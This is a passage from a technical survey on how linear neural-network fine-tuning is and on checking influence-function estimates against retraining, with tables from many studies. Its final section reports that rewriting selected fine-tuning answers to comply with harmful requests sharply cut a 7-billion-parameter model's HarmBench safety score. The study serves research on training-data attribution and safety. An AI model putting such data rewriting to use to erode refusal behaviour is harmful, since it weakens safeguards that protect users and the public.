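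### Expanding once and taking a long step

When a method runs gradient descent on a single quadratic expansion, a small error in curvature can determine whether it converges or diverges. In the simplified example, the oscillation shrinks at a sharpness of 6.6 but grows at 6.8, which is only 3 per cent higher. The quadratic may therefore be very accurate over one step and still diverge over hundreds of steps near the stability limit, while the real network settles. A lower learning rate avoids this problem if the quadratic has no negative curvature.

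A Newton step goes straight to the minimum of the quadratic, so it cannot build up such an oscillation. A 3 per cent error in curvature changes the Newton step along that direction by only about 3 per cent. But the curvature may change much more over a long displacement $\Delta$. If the Hessian changes by at most $Ms$ over a distance $s$, the quadratic's error in the loss is at most $M\|\Delta\|^3/6$. Doubling the step can therefore make the error eight times larger, while the second-order term grows only fourfold. Damping shortens the step, mostly in flat directions, but does not correct for the change in curvature.

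For influence functions and one-shot unlearning, ending training at the edge of stability causes the same problem as stopping early, because both leave a nonzero gradient at the trained weights. If the central flow comes to rest there, $\nabla L=-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla S$, which can be far from zero. A Newton step from that point partly follows this gradient, in a direction that the original learning rate had blocked. Lowering the learning rate before expanding the loss stops the oscillation, but the gradient disappears only if training then continues until it reaches a minimum.

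## Measuring linearity in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning usually moves a model's weights much less than pretraining did, so a linearized model is more likely to describe fine-tuning accurately. Published results range from close agreement in some reinforcement-learning runs to complete failure in some supervised ones.

Most of these studies insert the weight change from ordinary fine-tuning into the linearized model, which tests linearity in the weights only for that change. The error is also hard to interpret without knowing how much fine-tuning changed the outputs, because if they barely changed, a prediction of no change would also have a small error.

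### Classification with prompts

Malladi and colleagues found lazy behaviour in 8 of 14 tasks using RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that fills in blanks in text. They fine-tuned it on 16 or 64 examples per label and repeated each experiment with five random training sets. A run counted as lazy if it met three criteria:

- A classifier built from the kernel at the pretrained weights reached at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's score.
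- The linearized model, with the fine-tuned weights inserted, gained at least half as much over the pretrained model as fine-tuning did.
- The kernel's entries changed by less than twice their original size on average.

These limits are loose. In the three-weight network, moving each weight from 1 to 1.3 nearly triples the kernel, and the linear expansion captures only 75 per cent of the change in output, yet both values would fall within the limits. Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying measurements. Almost every task met the kernel-change criterion, so the other two criteria mostly determined which tasks passed.

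With 64 examples per label, the kernel classifier scored 89.2 per cent on the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 89.7 for fine-tuning. It trailed fine-tuning by much more at sorting questions by type (77.8 against 93.2) and at judging whether one sentence follows from another (65.5 against 77.3). Malladi and colleagues attribute these larger gaps to the prompts. The prompt for question types was just a colon, and the one for sentence pairs often produced ungrammatical text. Removing the prompt also widened the gap, from 3 points to as much as 16 on some tasks.

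This fits the theorem, which requires a task the pretrained model can already nearly solve. But on two sentence-pair tasks, the kernel classifier came close to fine-tuning even though the pretrained model did little better than chance. On two others, the kernel classifier fell far short of fine-tuning even though the pretrained model started well above chance.

Fine-tuning can be nonlinear even on a task that the kernel can solve. In classifying news topics, the kernel nearly matched fine-tuning with Adam, but the fine-tuned network was not close to its linearization. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the learning rate was responsible. They had picked the rate that gave the best accuracy, and with a much smaller one, the network might have learned the task while staying close to its linearization.

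### Penalties on weight changes

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested whether a penalty on the displacement makes fine-tuning more linear. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base, with penalties from 0 to 50, to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). They used cross-entropy loss and a version of Adam, although their theorems cover only squared error and gradient descent.

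The gap in the table is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and those of its linearized counterpart.

| Penalty | CoLA displacement | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 displacement | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
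| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The penalty reliably kept the weights closer to their starting point, but the gap didn't shrink steadily. On SST-2, a penalty of 0.1 cut the displacement by more than a third, but the gap grew. The strongest penalty gave the smallest gap on both tasks but, compared with no penalty, lowered accuracy by about 5 points on CoLA and 2 on SST-2.

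On SST-2, the strongest penalty reduced the displacement almost ninefold compared with no penalty. If the error scaled with the square of the displacement, as the remainder bound does, it would have fallen more than seventyfold, but the gap fell by only 39 per cent. This may be because the theory compares the network with a linearized model trained separately, so the gap includes differences between the two training paths as well as the linearization error at a single set of weights.

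The remaining disagreement was also large. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. On SST-2 it was 0.54 without a penalty and 0.32 with the strongest one. For a single review, the divergence is 0.54 if one model gives a label 90 per cent probability and the other gives it about 40 per cent, and 0.32 if the other gives it 53 per cent. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a strong penalty brings the two models closer, but it doesn't show that they become interchangeable.

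They also tried to predict fine-tuning results from the initial kernel. They computed it on 32 examples and took its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. When they fine-tuned the same matrices on four datasets, accuracy was higher where the condition number was lower. The condition number was much less useful for choosing which matrices to train. On IMDb film reviews, different choices of matrices gave condition numbers from about 10 to 5,899, while accuracy stayed between 89.5 and 89.6 per cent.

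### Larger models

Measurements on larger models look more favourable to linearity, but their metrics are easier to satisfy. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) use a linearized model to predict how a network would perform after training on different subsets of its tasks. They compute the gradients once, at the starting weights, and fit the linearized model to each subset without retraining the network.

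The average linearization error was 0.4 per cent in reinforcement learning of simulated robot tasks, 0.5 per cent for a language model given worked examples in its prompt, 1.0 per cent for an image classifier and 2.4 per cent for a small transformer doing modular arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues also report errors below 1 per cent for language models with up to 34 billion parameters.

These percentages are relative to the size of the output, not the size of its change. If each weight in the three-weight network moves by 0.003, even predicting no change gives an error below 1 per cent. The prompt experiment also provides little evidence about fine-tuning, because it concerns the choice of examples in the prompt.

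An approximation whose output errors look small can still predict the results of retraining poorly. For modular addition, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results of training on different subsets of the data was only 0.30.

*Where You Backpropagate Matters* reports an average weight drift below 0.011 in every parameter group of the language model LLaMA 3-8B. The paper uses the linearized theory to help choose which token positions to train, but does not claim that fine-tuning is exactly lazy.

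That caution is justified because even a small drift can change the kernel. Comparing the kernels before and after fine-tuning is a more direct test, but it can miss changes too. The usual measure, kernel alignment, is the cosine of the angle between two kernels treated as vectors, so it depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. In the models the study tested, the kernels for single token positions had an effective rank (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one) of 1.5 to 5.2. For example, a kernel with one eigenvalue of 1 and ten of 0.05 has an effective rank of 1.5. If training replaced all ten smaller directions with new ones, the alignment would still be about 0.98. Those smaller directions may matter for examples that the main one doesn't help with.

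### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, took six publicly released fine-tuned models, linearized the model each one started from, and applied the weight changes from training to that linearization. They then measured the KL divergence between the probabilities of each fine-tuned model and those of its linearization. The last column gives the percentage of weights that training left unchanged.

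| Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Training | Divergence | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised, mixed data | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised, maths and code | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | RLVR, maths | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | RLVR, code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
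| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR, maths | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | RLVR, maths | 0.052 | 79.3% |

For supervised fine-tuning, both linearized models did worse than a model that gives all of Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens the same probability, which would have a divergence of at most 11.9. For RLVR, the divergence was small but not negligible. A divergence of 0.042 corresponds to one model giving a token 90 per cent probability and the other 79 per cent, though this is an average, so most tokens may barely differ while a few differ a lot.

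Leaving many weights unchanged was not enough to make a model linear. A larger share of weights stayed the same in Klear-Reasoner than in DeepScaleR or DeepCoder, yet Klear-Reasoner had the largest divergence in the table.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared kernels before and after training for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 256 inputs and the feed-forward layers. The relative changes in the kernel's entries clustered tightly around zero after RLVR but were spread much more widely after supervised fine-tuning. Internal activations also changed less under RLVR. These results agree with the low divergences, but they come from single runs without error bars.

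The supervised models trained on different data and may have moved further, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is inherently more linear. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report how far each fine-tuned model diverged from its starting model. If a model's probabilities diverged by only 0.05 during RLVR, the starting model would predict the result about as well as the linearization does. A better test would compare the two kinds of training at equal displacement or equal change in outputs.

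### Straight paths in time

Wang and colleagues measured linearity in time and found that weights follow nearly straight lines during RLVR. Across 12 RLVR settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the median $R^2$ for the weights (the share of the variance that a straight line explains) was between 0.73 and 0.87. They found similar values for the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of answers.

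The value of about 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning is hard to compare with these. Wang and colleagues say it came from the same base model, but they list a different one in their settings, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on school-level maths problems. The learning rate was also 0.001, a thousand times the usual rate in the RLVR runs.

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noisy rewards. RLVR algorithms typically reward or penalize every token in an answer according to whether the final result is correct. As a result, much of the signal for any one token is noise. Over many steps the noise averages out and leaves a steady drift. To test this explanation, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens. The median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell when they added more noise. Noise can make paths straighter, but it accounts for only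 part of the difference between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. They also prove that the RLVR gradient stays close to a fixed direction, but the proof assumes lazy training.

An $R^2$ above 0.7 is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems. A straight line fitted to a quantity that grows as the cube of time has an $R^2$ of 0.84. Even for random walks with no trend, straight lines fitted to each of many walks account for 60 per cent of the total variance.

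A high $R^2$ over time is also weak evidence of linearity in the weights. If the three weights in $f=abc$ each move from 1 to 2 at constant speed, a straight line fitted to the output over time has an $R^2$ of 0.97, but the linear expansion at the starting point captures only 43 per cent of the output's change. The expansion misses the rest because it uses only the slope at the start, whereas the line is fitted to the whole path.

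Wang and colleagues do have some direct evidence about nonlinearity in the network. If a layer's weight matrix and its input both change at constant speed, their product contains a term that grows with the square of time:

$$(W_0+t\,\Delta W)(x_0+t\,\Delta x)=W_0x_0+t\,(\Delta W\,x_0+W_0\,\Delta x)+t^2\,\Delta W\,\Delta x .$$

In a representative layer, the last term was small compared with the others. Most of the change in the layer's output came from changes in its input, which had built up over the earlier layers. This result makes nearly linear outputs plausible, although it doesn't measure the linearization error of the whole network.

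Both studies include DeepScaleR. Wang and colleagues found a median $R^2$ of 0.85 for its weights, and Nguyen and colleagues found a divergence of 0.06 from its linearization. These results are some evidence that the model's weights followed a roughly straight path and that its linearization was accurate. At higher learning rates, the linearization may be less accurate even though the paths stayed straight, but neither study measured the linearization error in such a run.

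### Extrapolating the weights

If weights keep moving at constant speed, two checkpoints are enough to predict later ones. For checkpoints at steps $t_0$ and $t_1$, Wang and colleagues estimate the weights at a later step $t'$ as

$$W_{t'}=W_{t_0}+\frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\,(W_{t_1}-W_{t_0}).$$

Extrapolating from steps 0 and 300 improved accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, up to about step 900, beyond which accuracy fell. Any error in the estimated direction grows with the distance extrapolated, so the researchers alternated extrapolation with ordinary training to correct it.

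The largest speed-up, 6.1-fold, came from alternating 20 steps of RLVR with 100 extrapolated steps. This method passed 38 per cent accuracy after 180 real training steps, while ordinary RLVR took 1,100. To reach 40 per cent, a schedule alternating 100 real steps with 100 extrapolated steps took 900 real steps, a speed-up of only 1.6-fold.

With the same number of real training steps, extrapolation gave higher accuracy than ordinary training on all three maths benchmarks at every budget tested. On a coding benchmark, it was slightly better at two budgets and slightly worse at the other two. The lengths of the real and extrapolated stretches varied between budgets, and the best distance to extrapolate depends on the task, so a new application would need some tuning.

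Raising the learning rate did not work as well. A tenfold increase lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42 to 32 per cent. According to Wang and colleagues, individual gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of training, so a higher rate mostly amplifies noise. The difference between two checkpoints averages over many gradients, so its direction is less noisy.

They also extrapolated the logits (the scores that a model turns into token probabilities) from two checkpoints. This beat ordinary training on all four benchmarks, raising accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41.9 to 44.6 per cent. Logit extrapolation avoids some of the damage that late training can do, but it doesn't produce new weights.

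Extrapolating weights and extrapolating outputs require different kinds of linearity. In the three-weight example, linearly extrapolating the weights from the first tenth of the path gives the final weights exactly, and the network with those weights correctly outputs 8. Linearly extrapolating the output from the same tenth gives only 4.3. A successful weight extrapolation is therefore evidence that the weights change linearly with time, but the network's output may still be highly nonlinear in the weights.

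### Long training and hard problems

Most of the favourable results come from tasks close to what the model could already do. Malladi and colleagues used small classification datasets, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used two-way classification. The RLVR runs were longer, but four of the models in the table trained only on maths or code, which their starting models already handled to some extent. The largest failures came from supervised training on reasoning data. These results do not show how close fine-tuning is to linear when a model has to learn something unfamiliar.

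Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hard problems eventually push RLVR out of the lazy regime. In a small controlled experiment, they trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then trained it further with rewards for correct answers. The more uneven the original data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits and the fewer weights changed. The initial kernel was also less aligned with the labels on data made up mostly of rare digits, which would explain the slow learning if the kernel stayed nearly fixed.

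They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems of different difficulty and measured the share of olympiad benchmark problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training on hard problems for 512 steps raised this share from 68.8 to 69.9 per cent, while training on easy ones lowered it to 66.4 per cent. When they continued on the hard problems to 2,048 steps, the model solved more of the problems that the original model had failed to solve, but its accuracy on easy problems fell. The linearized model also began to fail.

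That is consistent with leaving the lazy regime, but it doesn't separate difficulty from the length of training. Training for more steps usually moves the parameters further, which would increase the linearization error on easy problems too. An equally long run on easy problems would show whether difficulty matters.

Slow progress on hard problems also has simpler explanations. Nguyen and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's accuracy after an earlier RLVR run on the full dataset, so their hard problems were those on which accuracy was still low after RLVR. Their training algorithm, GRPO, also learns only from differences in reward among answers to the same question. They sampled 16 answers per question. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, all 16 are wrong 85 per cent of the time, and the question then provides no gradient. Learning would be slow even if the kernel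 were free to change.

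## Influence functions checked by retraining

Researchers test an influence estimate for a deep network by training a new model without part of the training data. They then compare the actual change in some measurement, such as the loss on a test example, with the predicted change.

When checked against retraining, an influence estimate can rank groups of examples correctly but get the sizes of their effects wrong. Suppose removing three groups of examples changes a loss by 1, 4 and 9, and a method predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The ranking is correct, but the predicted sizes are 10 to 30 times too small. Some studies check only topical relevance, meaning whether the highest-scoring examples share a subject or a grammatical form with the output under study. An ordinary word search can often find such examples without estimating any effect.

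The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests ranking. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, compute it as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data.
2. Train models on each subset with different random seeds, and average the measurement over the seeds.
3. Predict the measurement for each subset by adding up the influence scores of its examples.
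4. Take the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values across the subsets, then average it over 100 test examples.

For GPT-2, a small language model, the second step required fine-tuning 1,000 models. A perfect ranking has an LDS of 1, and a random one has an LDS of about 0. Multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change the LDS, so a method can score well even if it badly underestimates group effects, as influence functions did in logistic regression.

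### Early agreement and later failures

Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017 and reported that the functions predicted the results of retraining a small convolutional network. According to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020), that network had only 2,600 parameters and was one of the few deep networks for which anyone had shown that influence estimates agreed with retraining.

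Basu and colleagues first tested influence functions on a network that classifies iris flowers and is small enough to compute the exact Hessian. When they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97. Without weight decay the Hessian had no inverse, and even with damping the correlation was only 0.51. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell as they added layers, which increased the curvature of the loss.

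For larger networks, they chose a test image, found the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it, and retrained the network without each one in turn. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, roughly in order of size.

| Network | Digits, highest-loss image | Digits, median-loss image | Photographs, highest-loss image | Photographs, median-loss image |
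|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With only 40 examples, two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of about 0.16, positive or negative, so the lowest values are barely distinguishable from zero. The results also depend on which training examples are tested. In the small network, estimates were accurate for the most influential examples but much worse for examples with low scores. This is partly expected, because even a small error can reorder examples whose true effects are nearly equal.

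On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. To save compute, Basu and colleagues continued from the trained weights for two more epochs without the chosen image, instead of retraining from scratch. But when they continued for two epochs on all the data, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. Much of what they measured was therefore probably the effect of the extra training rather than of the missing image.

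### Five sources of disagreement

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the gap between retraining and influence estimates into five parts. They started from ordinary retraining, changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate, and measured how far each change moved the network's outputs.

1. **Warm start.** Retraining begins at the trained weights instead of the original random ones.
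2. **Proximity.** A penalty keeps the weights near the trained ones, which is the effect of damping.
3. **Non-convergence.** The training loss gives way to an objective that the trained weights already minimize, so training for longer changes nothing by itself.
4. **Linearization.** A first-order expansion replaces the network and a quadratic replaces the loss.
5. **Solver error.** An approximate method solves the resulting linear equations.

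The warm-start gap can be large even in a model that is exactly linear in its weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero, and two training examples, one requiring $a+b=2$ and the other $a-b=2$. Gradient descent ends at $a=2$, $b=0$. Retraining from zero without the second example ends at $a=b=1$, so the prediction for $a-b$ drops from 2 to 0. Retraining from the trained weights changes nothing, because they still fit the first example perfectly. The influence estimate also predicts no change, because the second example has zero gradient at a perfect fit.

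The objective in the third step needs a definition. If $\theta^s$ are the trained weights and $j$ is the example to remove, it is

$$\sum_i D_i\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta^s)\big)-\ell_j(\theta)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ is the amount by which the loss on example $i$ exceeds its first-order expansion around the trained model's output. For squared error it is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs, and for cross-entropy it is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. The proximal Bregman response is the set of weights that minimizes the whole expression. It describes how the model would change if it were trained to do worse on example $j$ while its other predictions and its weights were kept close to their current values. A model trained without example $j$ could be quite different.

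The influence formula is a first-order estimate of the proximal Bregman response. At $\theta^s$ each $D_i$ has zero gradient with respect to the outputs, so the part of its Hessian that contains the network's second derivatives vanishes. This leaves the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, and the estimated weight change is $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_j(\theta^s)$. Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix are therefore exact to first order for this response, although they are ad hoc when the formula is used to estimate the effect of retraining.

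Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks for regression, image classification, image reconstruction and language modelling. The first three parts made up most of the disagreement, and the last two were at least ten times smaller in most networks. The table gives the rank correlations between the estimated changes in test loss and three kinds of actual change for networks that classify handwritten digits.

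| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Correlations based on twenty removals are imprecise, but those in the last column are clearly higher for most of these networks. In regularized logistic regression, where the theory applies, all five parts were small. In a two-layer language model, whose training was stopped early because it overfitted, non-convergence was the largest part. This matters for large language models because developers rarely train them to a minimum.

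Removing more data sharply increased the linearization part of the gap, while making the network wider reduced it. This is compatible with Basu and colleagues' finding that wider networks gave worse correlations with retraining, because linearization was only a small part of the total gap. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver parts but increased the proximity part, so the estimate was closer to the response it approximates, but that response was further from retraining.

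Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal Bregman response is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It would not support a claim that a model needed a particular document to produce some output. Later work often adopts it anyway. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats its estimates as approximations to this response, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses the response as its reference for groups of examples. An estimate that closely matches this response may still fail to predict the effect of retraining.

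### Damping and the inverse Hessian

Damping mostly changes the estimate in directions of low curvature. With $\lambda=0.001$, damping halves the estimated weight change along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue 0.001 but hardly affects the change along one with eigenvalue 1.

EK-FAC is a widely used approximation for models whose Gauss-Newton matrix is too large to store. It ignores interactions between layers and simplifies the matrix within each layer. The gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. EK-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, so it needs only one matrix of averages for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two of a million each. Unlike the simpler K-FAC, EK-FAC then corrects the eigenvalues. The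 independence assumption is only roughly true, and more data doesn't remove the resulting error.

Iterative solvers avoid that assumption but may need thousands of steps. Stopping early, after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$, has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, the extra damping is 0.01, ten times the intended value in the example above.

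Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They started from the EK-FAC solution and used the EK-FAC inverse to rescale each later step, and this method usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. In many of their experiments, the influence estimates reached an LDS of about 0.5. Averaging the estimates from several models trained with different seeds often raised this to 0.6.

The largest gain was in a convolutional network for classifying photographs, where the LDS with averaging rose from 0.25 to 0.6. If the values are normally distributed, this means ordering 71 per cent of pairs of subsets correctly instead of 58 per cent. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers, which left more room for improvement. Wang and colleagues also found that restricting the estimate to high-curvature directions lowered the LDS considerably. Heavy damping or stopping early can therefore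 discard useful information.

Bae and colleagues found that solver error is small, which seems to conflict with this result, but they used an iterative solver instead of EK-FAC and compared its error with gaps to individual retrained models. LDS averages over seeds, which removes much of the randomness in those gaps and probably makes the solver's errors easier to see.

### A covariance over nearby weights

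Another approach is to avoid inverting the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, consider many sets of weights near the trained weights $\theta^s$, each with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\Big).$$

The Bayesian influence of example $i$ on a measurement is minus the covariance between $\ell_i$ and the measurement across these weights. This is because upweighting example $i$ makes sets of weights with a high $\ell_i$ less likely. If the measurement also tends to be high for those sets, its average falls.

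With a single weight and a quadratic loss of curvature $h$, the weight is normally distributed with variance $1/(h+\gamma)$. If $\ell_i$ and the measurement are linear in the weight, with slopes $g_i$ and $g_m$, the Bayesian influence is $-g_i g_m/(h+\gamma)$, which is the usual influence formula with damping $\gamma$. For other losses, the Bayesian influence includes higher-order effects that the usual formula leaves out.

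Kreer and colleagues sample the weights by taking gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards $\theta^s$, recording the losses along the way. When they retrained a small image classifier on different subsets, their Bayesian method matched EK-FAC on LDS, with a slight advantage on smaller datasets, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. When they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling weights in language models.

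On larger language models, the Bayesian method was instead the faster one. On the largest tested, it was about a hundred times faster at scoring 400 text sequences against 18 queries. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so this comparison covers speed but not accuracy. The results also depend on $\gamma$, the amount of noise and the step size, and nobody yet has a reliable rule for choosing them.

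### Retraining gives a different answer each time

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes training as drawing one model from a probability distribution, because runs with different random seeds produce different models. Removing data changes the distribution, and a good attribution method should predict that change rather than the result of one run.

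On this view, a weak correlation with leave-one-out retraining may be weak evidence about the accuracy of the influence estimate. Suppose removing one example shifts the average loss by a hundredth of the loss's standard deviation across seeds. Making the shift twice as large as its standard error would take about 80,000 training runs with the example and as many without it. If a larger removal shifts the loss by a full standard deviation, eight runs of each kind are enough. This is a good reason to compute LDS from large random subsets and several seeds.

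Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that LDS measures only changes in the mean because it averages over seeds. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They propose versions of LDS that would also measure changes in this variation.

They also weaken the assumptions behind influence functions. If the learning rate decays suitably and training settles at a local minimum, which need not be unique, under some further conditions the derivative through the whole training run approaches the value given by the influence formula, apart from a component in flat directions.

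In Bae and colleagues' table, influence estimates agree much better with the proximal Bregman response than with retraining from the original starting weights, but some of that gap may come from noise. Retraining follows a long new path for each removal, so small differences can grow, while the proximal Bregman response starts from the trained weights and stays near them. The table can't separate the effect of noise from the difference between the two objectives. The LDS values of 0.5 to 0.6 suggest that influence estimates carry information about retraining, at least for the average effect of large removals.

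### Relevance and removal in language models

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions retrieve relevant training sentences, using GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on data that included the sentences containing it and another on the same data without them. They took test items that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions retrieved the removed sentences. They used retraining to confirm that the first model had learned the pattern or fact from those sentences, but not to measure the effect of individual high-scoring sentences.

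The study compared three approximations: K-FAC; TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients; and GradSim, which ignores curvature and compares gradients directly. To isolate the grammatical pattern, it ranked each training sentence by its influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself".

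In the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right pattern for phrases such as "There are few cars", but only 30 per cent did for reflexive pronouns. A standard word search scored 100 per cent on the pronouns, probably because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun. The best result for facts was 35 per cent. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest.

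The test for facts was also less reliable, because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, which left 52 usable facts for one training corpus and 261 for the other. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed, so some of these differences may not appear with other seeds.

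A sentence that lacks a grammatical pattern can still help a model learn it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" may help with "The boy hurt himself". A relevance test counts such a sentence as a miss, but retraining can show whether it matters. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 grammatical phenomena by retraining 270 models of 67 million parameters each. For each phenomenon, they set aside all sentences that contained it and ranked the rest with EK-FAC. They then removed the top 60,000, about 2.5 per cent of the training text, and retrained with the same initial weights and data order.

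Removing the highest-scoring sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the top sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, so those sentences were not simply useful for everything. Removing the sentences most similar in wording to the test items also lowered accuracy less than removing the highest-scoring ones.

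This is good evidence that the top of the ranking contains influential sentences, but it doesn't test the order within that group or, as Dai and colleagues point out, the predicted size of the effect. Their scores could not predict this size because the researchers divided each score by a measure of the length of the sentence's gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues normalized their scores in a similar way, which gave more weight to very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

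### Reweighting and rewriting examples

Removing training examples has worked less well in fine-tuning. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning examples for four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then selected the 2.5 per cent that should most encourage this behaviour ("helpful") or most discourage it ("harmful").

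Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. At other weights, the effect did not vary steadily with the change in weight. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better. Teaching the model to decline made it decline more often, and teaching it to answer had the opposite effect. Both effects were stronger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote randomly chosen examples.

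They repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests with the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2-7B. The table gives its scores on the benchmark HarmBench, where higher means safer. Without intervention, the model scored 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" | "Harmful" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
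| Rewrite answers to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples lowered the score, and doubling the weight of the "harmful" ones raised it. Both effects were the opposite of those predicted, but they are small enough to be noise. Rewriting answers so that they complied had a large effect, especially when the rewritten examples were the "helpful" ones. On another set of harmful requests, however, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the "helpful" ones, to 0.346 and 0.334 respectively.

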